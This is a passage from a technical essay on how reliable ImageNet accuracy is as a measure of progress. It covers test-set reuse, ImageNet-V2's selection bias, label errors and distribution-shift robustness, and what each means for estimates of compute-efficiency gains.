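These experiments still mix the effects of tuning with those of a change in the pictures. Recht and colleagues note that a cleaner test would need spare images from the original collection, which they did not have for either dataset. The creators of MNIST, a set of handwritten digits from 1994, had prepared 60,000 test digits but distributed only 10,000. In *Cold Case*, Yadav and Bottou (2019) traced the digits to their source and reconstructed the other 50,000. They found that after 25 years of experiments on the public digits, reported error rates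 were slightly off, but the ordering of classifiers remained broadly reliable. This supports the general pattern, but MNIST is a much easier task than ImageNet, so the result does not give a figure for ImageNet.

Kaggle competitions provide the same kind of test on a larger scale. Kaggle splits each test set into a public and a private part, usually at random. Contestants see their public score after every submission but learn their private score only after the contest ends. In a random split, both parts come from the same population, so a systematic difference between the scores is a direct estimate of the adaptivity gap. *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* (Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil et al., 2019) examined 120 competitions, including 34 scored by accuracy with at least 1,000 submissions each. Public and private accuracy matched closely in 33 of these 34, and the other one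 did not have a properly random split.

Among the top tenth of submissions, Roelofs and colleagues found some larger differences, but these were typically below one point. One contest to predict insurance purchases is close to ImageNet in size, with 59,657 public test cases and 24,532 submissions. Its best entries scored about one point higher on the public test cases than on the private ones. Across the four largest accuracy contests, differences too large to be due to chance were most common among the top submissions and least common among teams' first attempts, as one would expect from mild adaptive overfitting. Roelofs and colleagues caution that their statistical test treats submissions as independent, which they are not. Kaggle contests also end after a limited time, whereas research on ImageNet has built on earlier winners for more than a decade.

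### If every score is inflated alike

Recht and colleagues acknowledge that their comparison could not detect one form of adaptive overfitting. If tuning had raised every network's score by the same amount, each would lose that amount on new images, and neither the ranking nor the slope would change.

Experiments by Fregonara and colleagues suggest that tuning on test data works roughly this way. They trained 36,000 models on two image datasets and three language tasks. In each run they tried 30 random combinations of settings for a model, then compared the one that did best on validation data with the one that did best on test data. Choosing on the test data raised test accuracy by 0.08 to 0.18 points on CIFAR-10, and by up to 2.8 points on a language task with much less data. The increase was nearly uniform across models. When all models were tuned on the test data, only two pairs swapped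 places in the rankings, and the differences within both pairs were too small to rank them reliably. But random search is a mild form of tuning because each attempt ignores the results of earlier ones, whereas ImageNet researchers take earlier results into account.

If every network scored b points too high at every stage of training, the efficiency gain would hardly be affected. A measured accuracy of 79.1% would be a true accuracy of (79.1 − b)% for both AlexNet and EfficientNet-b0. The measured compute would be what each network needs to reach that lower accuracy, so the measured G(T, a) would equal the true gain at a − b. The 44-fold figure would be misleading only if the gain changed sharply between 79.1 − b and 79.1%. EfficientNet-b0 would still match AlexNet's true accuracy after four epochs.

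AlexNet may be the network least likely to benefit from such inflation, though. *Rip van Winkle's Razor* (Arora and Zhang, 2021) notes that AlexNet's designers developed it on the 2010 competition data and had to submit their paper before the 2012 contest began. The 2012 validation images may therefore have had no influence on its design, while later designers could tune on them freely. Comparing a model tuned on the test data with one that was not is unfair, and in 18 of 40 cases in experiments by Fregonara and colleagues, the tuned model overtook at least one untuned rival.

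Even so, the effect on the 44-fold gain is probably small, because EfficientNet-b0 was presumably still improving quickly when it passed the target. If its score is one point too high, AlexNet's is exact, and EfficientNet-b0 was gaining five points with each doubling of compute, the true gain would be about 38-fold, and the doubling time would lengthen from 15 to 16 months. The gain would fall to 11-fold only if EfficientNet-b0 was improving much more slowly, by half a point per doubling. Inflation matters more at the higher target of 92.9%, but the older network there is ResNet-50, whose designers could also tune on the 2012 images, so more of the inflation should cancel out in the comparison.

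### Why reuse did so little harm

The worst-case theory allows far more overfitting than these experiments found, and researchers have proposed several explanations. *The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015) offers one, based on a leaderboard that releases a new score only if a submission clearly beats the best so far. Otherwise it repeats the old record, so a contestant cannot combine hundreds of submissions that each scored slightly higher by chance. With this rule, the size of the test set needs to grow only with the logarithm of the number of submissions. Blum and Hardt suggest that researchers follow a similar rule without intending to, because they mostly build on methods that convincingly beat the previous best.

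Another explanation from Recht and colleagues is that researchers try only a narrow class of models. A network with millions of weights could in principle produce almost any set of answers, but researchers only score networks that a standard training procedure has fitted to the same 1.28 million images, and they discard those that fit the training images poorly. They therefore never consider a random guesser that happens to do well on the validation set.

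Arora and Zhang use a similar idea to bound the inflation. They count how many bits of instructions an expert would need to reproduce a network if the expert had learned nothing since the test set was created. Instructions of k bits can single out at most 2^k models, so a short description limits how far the network can have adapted to the test images. ResNet-152 has a measured top-5 error of 4.49%. If the expert already knows AlexNet, they count 426 bits, which bounds the true error at 7.39% with 95% confidence. If the expert does not know AlexNet, the count rises to 729 bits and the bound to 8.49%. These bounds allow an inflation of at most 2.9 or 4.0 points, but the actual inflation may be close to zero.

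Different networks also make many of the same mistakes. Mania and colleagues compared 66 ImageNet models and found that pairs of models were both right or both wrong on 85% of the images on average. If the models had made their mistakes independently, the figure would have been 62%. All 66 models were right on 27.8% of the images, and all were wrong on 4.7%. Scores become inflated when researchers try many models and keep the one that benefited most from chance. Chance tends to help or hurt similar models on the same images, so trying another one adds little inflation. On ImageNet, this similarity lets researchers safely score about four times as many models. That figure applies to models chosen in advance. Mania and colleagues also prove a bound for models chosen adaptively, but it requires a degree of similarity that they did not verify for ImageNet.

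Yadav and Bottou give a related explanation for MNIST, where rankings are stable because researchers compare classifiers on the same digits, so much of the luck cancels out. The number of classes may also matter. *The advantages of multiple classes for reducing overfitting from test set reuse* (Feldman, Frostig and Hardt, 2019) shows that more classes limit how much an analyst can gain from reusing a test set. Arora and Zhang object that the demonstration relies on an unnatural kind of data, so its relevance to ImageNet is unclear.

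Recht and colleagues found little evidence for choosing between the Ladder and the narrow class of models as explanations. Mania and colleagues expect that several of the explanations work together. Hardt (2025), in *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, discusses the broader complaint that competition should make any benchmark unreliable. This complaint applies Goodhart's law, which holds that a statistical measure becomes less reliable once people are under pressure to improve it. Under this pressure, ImageNet scores have so far remained much more reliable for comparing networks than for predicting accuracy on similar photographs, where a network that scored 83% may not score 83% again.

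The Ladder explanation may not extend to benchmarks with many scores. Allouah and Duchi (2026), in *How Reusable Are Benchmarks with Richer Feedback?*, study leaderboards that rank models by several criteria at once, where many more submissions can be the best at something and so reveal information about the test set. They prove that the protection can disappear once the number of criteria is around the logarithm of the number of submissions. They also attacked four language-model benchmarks with thousands of submissions. The 90th-percentile gap between scores on reused and fresh data averaged 8.4 points when the leaderboard showed results by task, and 4.1 points when it showed only new overall records. Research on efficient ImageNet networks mostly weighs two criteria, accuracy and compute, and for any small, fixed number of criteria their theorem still gives the mild logarithmic growth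 that Blum and Hardt found for one. Allouah and Duchi leave open how often ordinary model development, without a deliberate attack, would run into the problem.

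## Image difficulty and label errors

If tuning to the validation images did not cause most of the 11- to 14-point drop on ImageNet-V2, the new images must differ from the old ones. Recht and colleagues suspected that the Mechanical Turk vote caused the difference. They had votes on their whole pool of candidate images, so they could draw easier or harder test sets from it and compare the results.

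### Three samples from one pool

Recht and colleagues sampled ImageNet-V2 to match the selection frequencies of the original validation images. They drew a second sample of ten images per class from those that at least 70% of workers had accepted. Their third sample contains the ten images per class with the highest selection frequency. The table shows the average change in accuracy compared with the original validation set.

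| Sample | Mean selection frequency | Top-1 change (points) | Top-5 change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-V2 | 0.73 | −11.8 | −8.2 |
| At least 70% of workers | 0.85 | −3.2 | −1.2 |
| Ten most accepted per class | 0.93 | +2.1 | +1.8 |

The researchers drew the samples from the same pool of images and checked the labels by hand. Yet average top-1 accuracy was 14 points lower on the hardest sample than on the easiest, a gap about as large as the range among all the convolutional networks they tested that are clearly better than AlexNet.

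A simple model shows how harder images can lower every score and leave the ranking intact. Suppose each network has a skill s and each image a difficulty t, and the network classifies the image correctly with probability Φ(s − t), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If difficulty is normally distributed with mean μ and variance σ², the network's accuracy is

A = Φ((s − μ) / √(σ² + 1))

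If only μ rises, Φ⁻¹(A) falls by the same amount for every network. AlexNet's drop from 56.5% to 44.0% corresponds to a shift of 0.31. The same shift would lower PNASNet's accuracy from 82.9% to 73.7%, compared with the 72.2% measured on ImageNet-V2. One change in difficulty therefore accounts for nearly all of both drops. The remaining 1.5 points could reflect extra tuning in the newer network, sampling error, or a change in the spread of difficulty.

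However, the difficulty explanation is incomplete. ImageNet-V2 should have been slightly easier than the original validation set based on selection frequency, which averaged 0.71 for the original set.

### Why matching the votes made the images harder

Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020), in *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication*, traced this puzzle to noise in the workers' votes. An image's true selection frequency is the share of all possible workers who would say it matches its label. Recht and colleagues matched old and new images on an estimate of this frequency from about ten workers per image.

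Suppose every image is either clear, meaning 90% of workers would accept it, or doubtful, meaning 60% would. In the original set, 80% of images are clear because the set has already been through a vote, compared with 30% in the raw Flickr pool. Ten workers judge each image, and the researchers pair old and new images that exactly eight workers accepted.

A clear image gets exactly eight votes with probability 0.194, and a doubtful one with probability 0.121. Among the original images with eight votes, the share of clear ones is

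(0.8 × 0.194) / (0.8 × 0.194 + 0.2 × 0.121) ≈ 86%

In the Flickr pool, the same calculation with 0.3 and 0.7 gives 41%. The paired images have identical scores, but their true selection frequencies average 0.86 in the old set and 0.72 in the new one. If a network recognises 80% of clear images and 40% of doubtful ones, its accuracy will be about 75% on the old images and 56% on the new. The votes are unbiased for each image, but a high score is more likely to overstate the true selection frequency when the pool contains more doubtful images.

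Using more workers per image reduces the problem but does not remove it. In a simplified model from Engstrom and colleagues, the matched set is a blend of images like the original ones, with weight n/(n + c), and images like the unfiltered pool, with weight c/(n + c). Here n is the number of workers per image and c describes how tightly the true frequencies cluster. With their illustrative value of c = 4, ten workers per image leave 29% of the blend resembling the unfiltered pool, and forty leave 9%.

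To test the idea, Engstrom and colleagues collected new votes from 40 workers per image. The mean selection frequency was 85.2% for the original images and 80.7% for ImageNet-V2, so the new set was more than four points lower, where it had earlier appeared to be two points higher. Both figures are higher than before, partly because Engstrom and colleagues screened their workers. But the votes that Recht and colleagues had collected also support the idea. When Engstrom and colleagues repeated the matching with five of those older votes per image instead of ten, the accuracy gap grew from 12 to 14 points, as the theory predicts.

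They then estimated how networks would do on ImageNet-V2 if its images had the same true selection frequencies as the original ones. Reweighting by the 40-worker scores cut the average drop in accuracy from 11.7 to 5.7 points. Those scores are still noisy, so they tried two corrections. The jackknife, which estimates bias from how the result changes when one worker's vote is left out, left a drop of 4.6 points. A statistical model of the true frequencies left a drop of 3.6 points, with an uncertainty of 1.5, though this figure depends on the shape of the curves they fitted. In all three estimates, the matching accounts for at least half of the original drop.

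The remaining 3.6 points also limit how much tuning could have inflated all models' scores equally, which the original experiment could not detect. They include any adaptive overfitting as well as the effects of any other differences between the images. Unless those other differences made the new images easier, tuning raised the average score by at most about 3.6 points, or about five at the upper end of the estimate.

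However, the correction weakens one piece of evidence against overfitting. In their set of networks, the slope between old and new accuracy falls from 1.13 to 1.01 ± 0.09, so newer networks no longer gain more on the new images than on the old. With a slope of 0.92, the lower end of that range, a 26-point lead on the validation images would shrink by about two points on the new images, which would still leave most of the progress since AlexNet intact.

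### Pictures with several right answers

Some of the drop may come from scoring each image against a single label. *From ImageNet to Image Classification* (2020) reports that networks do much worse on images with several objects, but that the difference essentially disappears if the label of any object present counts as correct. In 650 of the study's 2,156 multi-object images, most annotators chose an object other than the labelled one as the main object.

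Anzaku, Mousavi and colleagues (2024), in *The Impact of the Single-Label Assumption in Image Recognition Benchmarking*, argue that ImageNet-V2 contains more images with several valid labels, about 48% compared with 16% in the original validation set. The 315 networks they tested lost roughly 6 to 14 points of accuracy on ImageNet-V2 under the usual single-label scoring. When any valid label counted as correct, the losses ranged from 0 to 11 points, and 78 networks lost less than one point.

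The two sets of labels came from different relabelling projects, though, and the more labels annotators add to an image, the easier it is for a network to give an acceptable answer. Anzaku and colleagues also cite *Evaluating Machine Accuracy on ImageNet* (2020), which reports a much smaller difference in how common multi-label images are. Shankar, Roelofs and colleagues labelled 1,000 images from each test set and found multiple labels in 30.0% of the old images and 34.4% of the new ones. Even if networks scored 30 points lower on multi-object images, that difference of 4.4 percentage points would explain only 1.3 points of the drop. In a newer relabelling of the original set, 33.3% of images have several classes, about twice the 16% that Anzaku and colleagues used. Multi-object images probably explain a small part of the drop, and much of the narrowing that Anzaku and colleagues report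 may come from the mismatch between the two sets of labels.

### Unusually typical photographs

Images that are hard for a network are not always hard for a person. Shankar and colleagues tested five trained people, who were about equally accurate on ImageNet and ImageNet-V2, while every network lost accuracy. On CIFAR-10, Recht and colleagues found no significant change in average human accuracy between old and new images, even on those that were hardest for networks. The new images are therefore still recognisable to people, but less like the ones the networks were trained on.

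Shirali and Hardt (2023), in *What Makes ImageNet Look Unlike LAION*, suggest what the networks had come to rely on. They recreated ImageNet from LAION-400M, a collection of 400 million web images with accompanying text. They kept an image if its text contained a class name and closely matched the class definition. Nobody looked at the images to select them. The result has 822,000 images in 915 of the 1,000 classes.

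Networks trained on ImageNet scored 5 to 12 points lower on this set. The scores of CLIP, a model trained to match images with text, differed by only about two points between the two sets, which suggests that the new images are not much harder to identify. CLIP may have had an advantage, since its text comparisons had helped select the images. The clearest difference between the sets was that the recreated images were more varied, resembling each other significantly less than ImageNet's do in almost two-thirds of the classes. The networks did worst in the classes where variety increased most.

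Shirali and Hardt attribute this to how people chose ImageNet's images. A caption such as "our new throne" reveals little about how the image looks, so choosing by caption preserves most of the variety. Workers who see the image tend to accept the most typical views, which makes the set more uniform. The three samples of Recht and colleagues fit this account. Samples that required more agreement among workers had more similar images within each class, and they resembled ImageNet more and the set built from captions less.

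This suggests that selection frequency measures how typical an image is as well as how clear. It also means that ImageNet accuracy measures recognition of unusually typical photographs. Shirali and Hardt tested ResNets and later designs but not AlexNet, so their experiment cannot show whether newer methods benefited more than older ones from typical images.

### Wrong labels and the accuracy ceiling

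ImageNet-V2 also cannot be used to detect tuning to ImageNet's labelling procedure. Its images were labelled by a copy of that procedure, so a network that has learned the procedure's quirks can benefit from them on the new images as well as the old. Testing for this requires new labels rather than new images.

Beyer, Hénaff and colleagues relabelled the validation set in *Are we done with ImageNet?* (2020). They used several networks to propose labels for each image and kept the original label where all the networks agreed with it. For the other 24,889 images, five people judged each proposed label. The researchers discarded the 3,163 images for which no label survived, which left 57,553 labels for 46,837 images. An answer counts as correct if it matches any of the image's labels.

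| Network | Top-1, original labels (%) | Top-1, new labels (%) |
|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 56.36 | 62.88 |
| VGG-16 | 71.56 | 79.01 |
| ResNet-50 | 76.10 | 82.94 |
| NASNet-A Large | 82.60 | 87.56 |
| BiT-L | 87.55 | 90.54 |
| Noisy Student | 88.38 | 90.55 |

Each point of accuracy gained on the original labels came with a gain of 0.86 points on the new labels among the less accurate half of the networks tested, but only 0.51 points among the more accurate half. Noisy Student, a network trained partly on labels produced by another network, leads BiT-L by 0.83 points on the original labels but by only 0.01 on the new ones.

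Part of this flattening is unavoidable because scores on the new labels are higher and have less room to rise. Comparing the share of errors removed corrects for this. From AlexNet to ResNet-50, the error rate fell by 45% on the original labels and 54% on the new ones. From ResNet-50 to Noisy Student, it fell by 51% on the original labels and 45% on the new ones. The later gains were therefore mostly real, but the original labels made them look somewhat larger than they were and made the earlier gains look smaller.

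Beyer and colleagues also found direct signs that networks had learned ImageNet's labelling quirks, including which of several correct labels an image tends to have. Most pictures of a desktop computer also show a monitor and a keyboard. If a network recognised everything in these pictures and named one valid class at random, it would match the original label "desktop computer" 29.9% of the time. VGG-16 matched it 60.0% of the time and Noisy Student 71.1%.

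Two years later, *When does dough become a bagel?* (Vasudevan, Caine and colleagues, 2022) reviewed every mistake a few top models made on a subset of images with multiple labels, where the best models exceeded 97% accuracy. Nearly half of the supposed mistakes were correct answers, but 40% were obviously wrong to human reviewers.

*Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever* (Volkov, Kisel and colleagues, 2026) presents ReImageNet, the most thorough relabelling so far, made by seven trained annotators with suggestions from AI models. It reports that about 12% of the original labels are wrong, including those on the 3.8% of images that show none of the 1,000 classes. A model that named only objects present in the images could therefore score at most about 88% on the original labels.

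Networks can exceed this ceiling by reproducing the wrong labels. EVA-02, the most accurate network that Volkov and colleagues tested, matches the original label on 91.3% of the images that show at least one ImageNet class. The original label is wrong for 4,150 of these images, and the published scores imply that EVA-02 gave the same wrong label for at least 1,370 of them, or a third. The training labels probably contain the same systematic confusions, for instance between two similar species of snake, and the network learned them.

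The exact ceiling is uncertain because the relabellings disagree. Guo (2026), in *Hard or Mislabeled?*, found that ReImageNet and the older relabelling by Beyer and colleagues agree for only 86% of images on whether the original label is right. By the older relabelling, 15.7% of the original labels are wrong, which would put the ceiling near 84%.

Guo also examined the hardest images, those misclassified by every one of 66 networks trained on ImageNet labels. The validation set contained 1,892 such images. Of those that annotators could decide on, 61% had a wrong label, and another 26% had a correct label but showed several labelled objects. ImageNet-V2 contained 726 such images, and 67% of them had wrong labels. The last few points of accuracy therefore depend heavily on images that are not a fair test of recognition.

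### Which efficiency thresholds are affected

AlexNet-level accuracy is far below the maximum achievable. A network at this level gets more than 40% of images wrong by top-1 accuracy, and most of those errors are real mistakes rather than faults in the labels. Top-5 scoring also reduces the problem of images that contain several objects. The improvement from AlexNet to ResNet-50 looks at least as large with the new labels, which strengthens the case for progress in this range. The relabelled scores are top-1 accuracies of fully trained networks, so they are only indirect evidence about EfficientNet-b0 in its fourth epoch. But if that network was still improving quickly, a small shift in its score from relabelling or adaptive overfitting would barely change the 44-fold gain.

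ResNet-50's accuracy is a less reliable target. SimCLR, a network that learns mostly from unlabelled images, beats ResNet-50 by 0.46 points on the original labels but trails it by 0.12 points on the labels from Beyer and colleagues. For a network that gains half a point with each doubling of compute, this 0.58-point difference equals a factor of 2.2 in compute, which is substantial next to the 10-fold gain that Hernandez and Brown reported at this accuracy level. The difference would matter little if accuracy rose steeply with compute.

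At top-1 thresholds in the high 80s, the result can depend on which labels are used. If each half point there also takes a doubling of compute, Noisy Student's lead over BiT-L is equivalent to about a threefold difference in compute on the original labels and almost none on the new ones. The 88% threshold, for which Erdil and Besiroglu give a halving time of 0.67 months, is right at the ceiling implied by ReImageNet. Some of the compute used to reach that threshold may go into learning to reproduce wrong labels.

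The original labels can also hide progress. GPT-5.4, a language model that accepts images, scores 72.5% on the original labels and 77.6% on the corrected ones, while EVA-02 gains only 0.05 points from the correction. The original labels would therefore understate the compute efficiency of a method that recognises objects well but has not learned ImageNet's labelling habits, and overstate that of a method that learns those habits quickly.

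## Distribution shift and effective robustness

ImageNet-V2 was built using ImageNet's collection procedure, so results on it reveal little about how networks perform on other kinds of images. Other test sets introduce a large distribution shift, a systematic difference between the training and test images. Their images still show ImageNet classes, but may be blurred photographs or pencil drawings. The efficiency gain shrinks on such images only if newer networks lose more accuracy than expected from their ImageNet scores.

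### What each test set changes

| Test set | What differs from ImageNet | Contents |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-C | Digital damage such as noise, blur, fog and compression | The validation images with 15 corruptions, each at 5 strengths |
| ObjectNet | Background, rotation and viewpoint | New photographs of objects, with 113 classes shared with ImageNet |
| ImageNet-Sketch | Style | Black-and-white sketches of the ImageNet classes |
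| ImageNet-R | Style | 30,000 paintings, toys, sculptures and other renditions of 200 classes |
| ImageNet-A | Chosen because a network failed on them | 7,500 unmodified photographs of 200 classes |

Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019), in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, made ImageNet-C by corrupting the existing ImageNet validation images with software. Any drop in accuracy must come from the corruption, because nothing else about the images has changed. But ImageNet-C keeps the validation set's wrong labels, and its scores still reflect any tuning to those images. To score a network, they add up its errors over the five strengths of each corruption, divide by AlexNet's errors on the same images, and average this ratio over the 15 corruptions. This average is called the mean corruption error and is 100% for AlexNet by definition.

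For ObjectNet, crowd workers photographed objects under instructions that controlled the background, rotation and viewpoint, as *Rethinking Natural Adversarial Examples for Classification Models* (2021) describes. These controls break the usual link between an object and its surroundings. But because the dataset's designers chose the share of odd angles, an ObjectNet score does not estimate accuracy on everyday photographs.

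The style sets contain the kinds of images, such as drawings and paintings, that ImageNet's annotators were told to avoid. Recht and colleagues gave the same instructions for ImageNet-V2. *Learning Robust Global Representations by Penalizing Local Predictive Power* (Wang, Ge and colleagues, 2019) introduced ImageNet-Sketch to test whether networks can recognise objects without colour and texture. ImageNet-R, from *The Many Faces of Robustness* (2020), covers many more styles but only 200 classes. Choosing among 200 classes is easier than choosing among 1,000, so a fair comparison uses a network's ImageNet accuracy on the same 200.

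ImageNet-A needs the most care. Hendrycks, Zhao and colleagues (2019), in *Natural Adversarial Examples*, downloaded pictures from websites such as Flickr and iNaturalist and ran two versions of ResNet-50 on ten crops of each picture. They deleted a picture if either network classified any crop correctly or gave the right class more than 15% confidence. They then limited how often the same misclassification could appear and checked the remaining pictures by eye. The filter cut the dragonfly pictures from 81,413 to 8,925, the limit on repeats cut them to 1,452, and the final set contained 80.

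Because the filter puts ResNet-50 near zero on ImageNet-A by construction, a newer network's lead over ResNet-50 on these images is a misleading measure of progress. Hendrycks and colleagues estimate human accuracy on the images at about 90%. DenseNet-121, which played no part in the selection, also did poorly. It scored about 2%, although ordinary networks typically exceed 90% on normal ImageNet pictures of the same classes.

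### Deriving the line

Accuracies on two test sets often fall on a straight line, and Recht and colleagues' model of skill and difficulty shows how this could happen. A network with skill s classifies an image correctly when the image's difficulty plus a standard normal random number is at most s. For images whose difficulty has mean μ and variance σ², that sum has variance σ² + 1, and the network's accuracy is Φ((s − μ) / √(σ² + 1)).

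The function Φ⁻¹ undoes Φ and puts accuracy on what statisticians call the probit scale, where 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes about 1 and 98% about 2. Let A₁ be the network's accuracy on the original images and A₂ its accuracy on the shifted ones. Then

Φ⁻¹(A₁) = (s − μ₁) / √(σ₁² + 1)

Φ⁻¹(A₂) = (s − μ₂) / √(σ₂² + 1)

Solving the first equation for s and substituting it into the second gives

Φ⁻¹(A₂) = u × Φ⁻¹(A₁) + v

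u = √(σ₁² + 1) / √(σ₂² + 1)

v = (μ₁ − μ₂) / √(σ₂² + 1)

Because u and v do not depend on the skill s, all networks lie on one line. Harder images make v negative, and a wider spread of difficulty makes u smaller than 1.

Suppose a shift leaves the spread unchanged, so u = 1, and makes the images hard enough that v = −1. A network with AlexNet's top-1 accuracy of 56.5% would fall to about 20%, one with ResNet-50's 76.1% to about 39%, and one with 90% to about 61%. They would lose 36, 38 and 29 points respectively, even though the images became harder by the same amount for all three.

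If the old and new methods follow the same line throughout training, the efficiency gain carries over in full. In the example, any network that reaches 56.5% on ImageNet reaches 20% on the shifted images at the same point in training. Each method therefore needs as much compute to reach the second target as the first, so the ratio G is the same for both targets.

The same example shows that equal losses under shift do not mean that progress failed to carry over. Hendrycks and Dietterich found that the extra errors caused by corruption hardly changed between AlexNet and ResNet, and concluded that robustness relative to clean accuracy had not improved. In the example, AlexNet and ResNet-50 also lose almost the same number of points, because both are on the line. Yet ResNet-50's error rate on the shifted images would be 0.77 times AlexNet's, which happens to match ResNet-50's mean corruption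 error of 76.7%.

Recht and colleagues warn that their model is an illustration and should not be taken as the true explanation. It describes each network by a single number and each image by another, so it cannot represent a network that is unusually good with sketches and unusually bad with blurred images.

### Accuracy beyond the line

Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, turned departures from the line into a measure. They fit the line to ordinary networks and use it to predict accuracy on shifted images from accuracy on ImageNet. Effective robustness is what remains:

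effective robustness = accuracy on shifted images − accuracy predicted by the line

A hypothetical network scores 76.1% on ImageNet and 45% on the shifted images above. The line predicts 38.6% on the shifted images, so the network's effective robustness is 6.4 points. A network on the line would need about 81% on ImageNet to reach 45% on the shifted images. If the new method in a comparison has this advantage and the old one does not, the efficiency gain will be larger on the shifted images than on ImageNet, but it will be smaller if the new method falls below the line.

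Effective robustness can also rise when a classifier gets worse. Suppose a network on the line, with 76.1% accuracy on ImageNet and 38.6% under distribution shift, guesses at random on half the images. Its scores fall to about 38% and 19%. The line predicts about 10% under shift for a network with 38% on ImageNet, so guessing raises effective robustness from zero to almost 10 points.

Taori and colleagues therefore also report relative robustness, the change in accuracy on shifted images when a technique is added to a given network. One of their tests uses short video clips and scores a network on the worst of several nearly identical frames. On one set of these clips, networks trained adversarially, on images altered to cause errors, had an average effective robustness of 6.7 points. But adversarial training lowered the accuracy of ResNet-50 models on the shifted frames by an average of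 8.5 points.

### How often the line holds

Taori and colleagues tested 204 ImageNet models under 213 conditions. Their 78 standard models, trained only on ImageNet without special measures for robustness, range from AlexNet to EfficientNet, so they cover the period of the 44-fold efficiency gain. The researchers fitted a line relating these models' accuracy on ImageNet to their accuracy on each new test set. They used the logit scale, log(A / (1 − A)), where A is accuracy, which has nearly the same shape as the probit scale. The line accounted for nearly all of the variation in accuracy on ImageNet-V2 (r² = 1.00), and for 95% on ObjectNet and on single frames from a set of video clips. It accounted for 83% on a second video set, whose categories match ImageNet's poorly.

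New designs did not raise accuracy substantially beyond what the line predicts. The newer networks therefore look no more robust than AlexNet, but the result supports the efficiency estimate, because designs that gained accuracy by learning peculiarities of ImageNet photographs should have fallen below the line on ObjectNet.

Most techniques meant to improve robustness did little on the natural shifts. The testbed includes 86 models that use such techniques, including adversarial training and special data augmentation. Robustness to digital corruptions correlated only weakly with robustness on ImageNet-V2 (0.24), and robustness to adversarial images had almost no correlation with it (−0.05). An improvement on ImageNet-C, which tests digital corruptions, is therefore weak evidence that a model will be more robust on new photographs.

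Changes in image style are a partial exception. On ImageNet-R, combining two methods of altering training images gave an effective robustness of 11.2 points, and one adversarially trained model reached 22.7. In *Robust and Generalizable Visual Representation Learning via Random Convolutions* (2020), AlexNet's accuracy on ImageNet-Sketch rose from 10.3% to 18.1% when random filters altered its training images. The original images and the network stayed the same, so the improvement came from the training method. Measuring efficiency on ordinary ImageNet photographs would miss most of that method's value.

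*Accuracy on the Line* (Miller, Taori and colleagues, 2021) extended the test to other data, using more than 3,000 trained models and 100,000 evaluations.

| Training data | Shifted test set | Models | R² of the line |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | ImageNet-V2 | 219 | 0.996 |
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10.2, a newly collected test set | 1,060 | 0.997 |
| CIFAR-10 | CINIC-10, with images taken from ImageNet | 949 | 0.991 |
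| Satellite images, 2002 to 2013 | Satellite images, 2016 to 2018 | 162 | 0.984 |
| Wildlife camera photographs | Cameras in other places, networks first trained on ImageNet | 66 | 0.881 |
| Wildlife camera photographs | Cameras in other places, networks trained from scratch | 63 | 0.536 |

On CIFAR-10, even methods older than deep networks followed the same line. Changing a network's size, its settings or the number of training images, or stopping its training early, moved it along the line but not away from it. When Miller and colleagues scored networks after every epoch, the line still fitted with an R² of 0.99. The early-stopping result matters because Hernandez and Brown compare a fully trained AlexNet with an EfficientNet-b0 in its fourth epoch. Miller and colleagues found the same pattern on satellite images and several other datasets, but they do not report the epoch-by-epoch check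 for ImageNet.

They also offer a theory of why the line is so common. It concerns two classes of points in a space with d dimensions, each scattered evenly around its own centre. The shift rescales the distance between the centres by α and the scatter by γ, and moves the centres in a random direction. For any linear classifier fixed before that direction is drawn,

Φ⁻¹(A₂) ≈ (α / γ) × Φ⁻¹(A₁)

and the error of this approximation shrinks like 1/√d. In a space with many dimensions, a random direction is almost certain to have little to do with any particular classifier, so it favours none of them.

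The theory suggests two ways that classifiers can depart from the linear trend in accuracy. Someone can choose the shift with knowledge of the classifiers, much as the images in ImageNet-A were chosen with knowledge of ResNet-50. The training data can also contain information about the shift, as a large web collection may.

### Where the line bends, breaks or reverses

Accuracy on ImageNet-A is far from linear in accuracy on ImageNet. Taori and colleagues found that networks less accurate than ResNet-50 on ImageNet score close to chance on ImageNet-A, which is 0.5% with 200 classes. Above ResNet-50's accuracy, each additional point on ImageNet brings at least eight points on ImageNet-A. The set would therefore hide almost all progress between AlexNet and ResNet-50 and exaggerate later progress. It cannot be used to test an efficiency gain at AlexNet's level, because accuracies so close to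 chance do not distinguish the networks.

Designs with similar accuracy on clean images can differ more on digitally corrupted ones. VGG-11 and the newer ResNet-18 have clean top-1 error rates of 31.0% and 30.2%, but Hendrycks and Dietterich report mean corruption errors of 93.5% and 84.7%. On pixelated images, VGG-11 makes 7% more errors than AlexNet, while ResNet-18 makes 20% fewer.

Miller and colleagues found that the type of noise also matters. When they added random noise independently to every pixel of CIFAR-10 images, the line explained only 44% of the variation. When the noise had the same statistical structure as the images, the line explained 93%. Their theory predicts such a difference because it requires the shift to preserve the shape of the scatter.

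The clearest failure is on Camelyon17, a collection of tissue images in which a network must detect tumours. The shifted images come from a hospital absent from the training data. Networks with 95% accuracy on familiar hospitals scored anywhere from about 50%, which is chance, to 95% on the new one, so the first score was almost no help in predicting the second.

The relation can even reverse. Teney, Oh and colleagues (2022), in *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets*, retrained the last layer of ten Camelyon17 networks for one to ten epochs, with ten random starts each. Within nearly every network, longer training slightly raised accuracy on familiar hospitals and lowered it on the new one. They found reversals to varying degrees on four of five other datasets. In one of these, classifiers must tell land birds from water birds, and the background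 usually indicates the answer. If the new test images show water birds on land, a classifier that relies more on the background will do better on the old images and worse on the new ones.

Teney and colleagues argue that earlier studies missed such reversals because they mostly compared finished networks of different designs. When Teney and colleagues kept only the classifiers trained for ten epochs and plotted all ten networks together, the downward trends disappeared. ImageNet also has many wrong labels, and *Accuracy on the wrong line* (Sanyal, Hu and colleagues, 2024) shows that wrong labels can reverse the relation too if the images contain many irrelevant features that a network could use to fit the wrong labels.

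These results show that the line does not always hold. Taori and colleagues found clear upward trends on ImageNet's own shifted sets, and these results do not show a reversal there. Teney and colleagues place ImageNet-V2 among the mildest shifts, for which they expect the line to hold. The efficiency gain is therefore fairly likely to hold on new photographs of familiar objects, but there is much less reason to expect it on hospital slides, where the cues that identify a class may change completely.

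### Web data and the rise above the line

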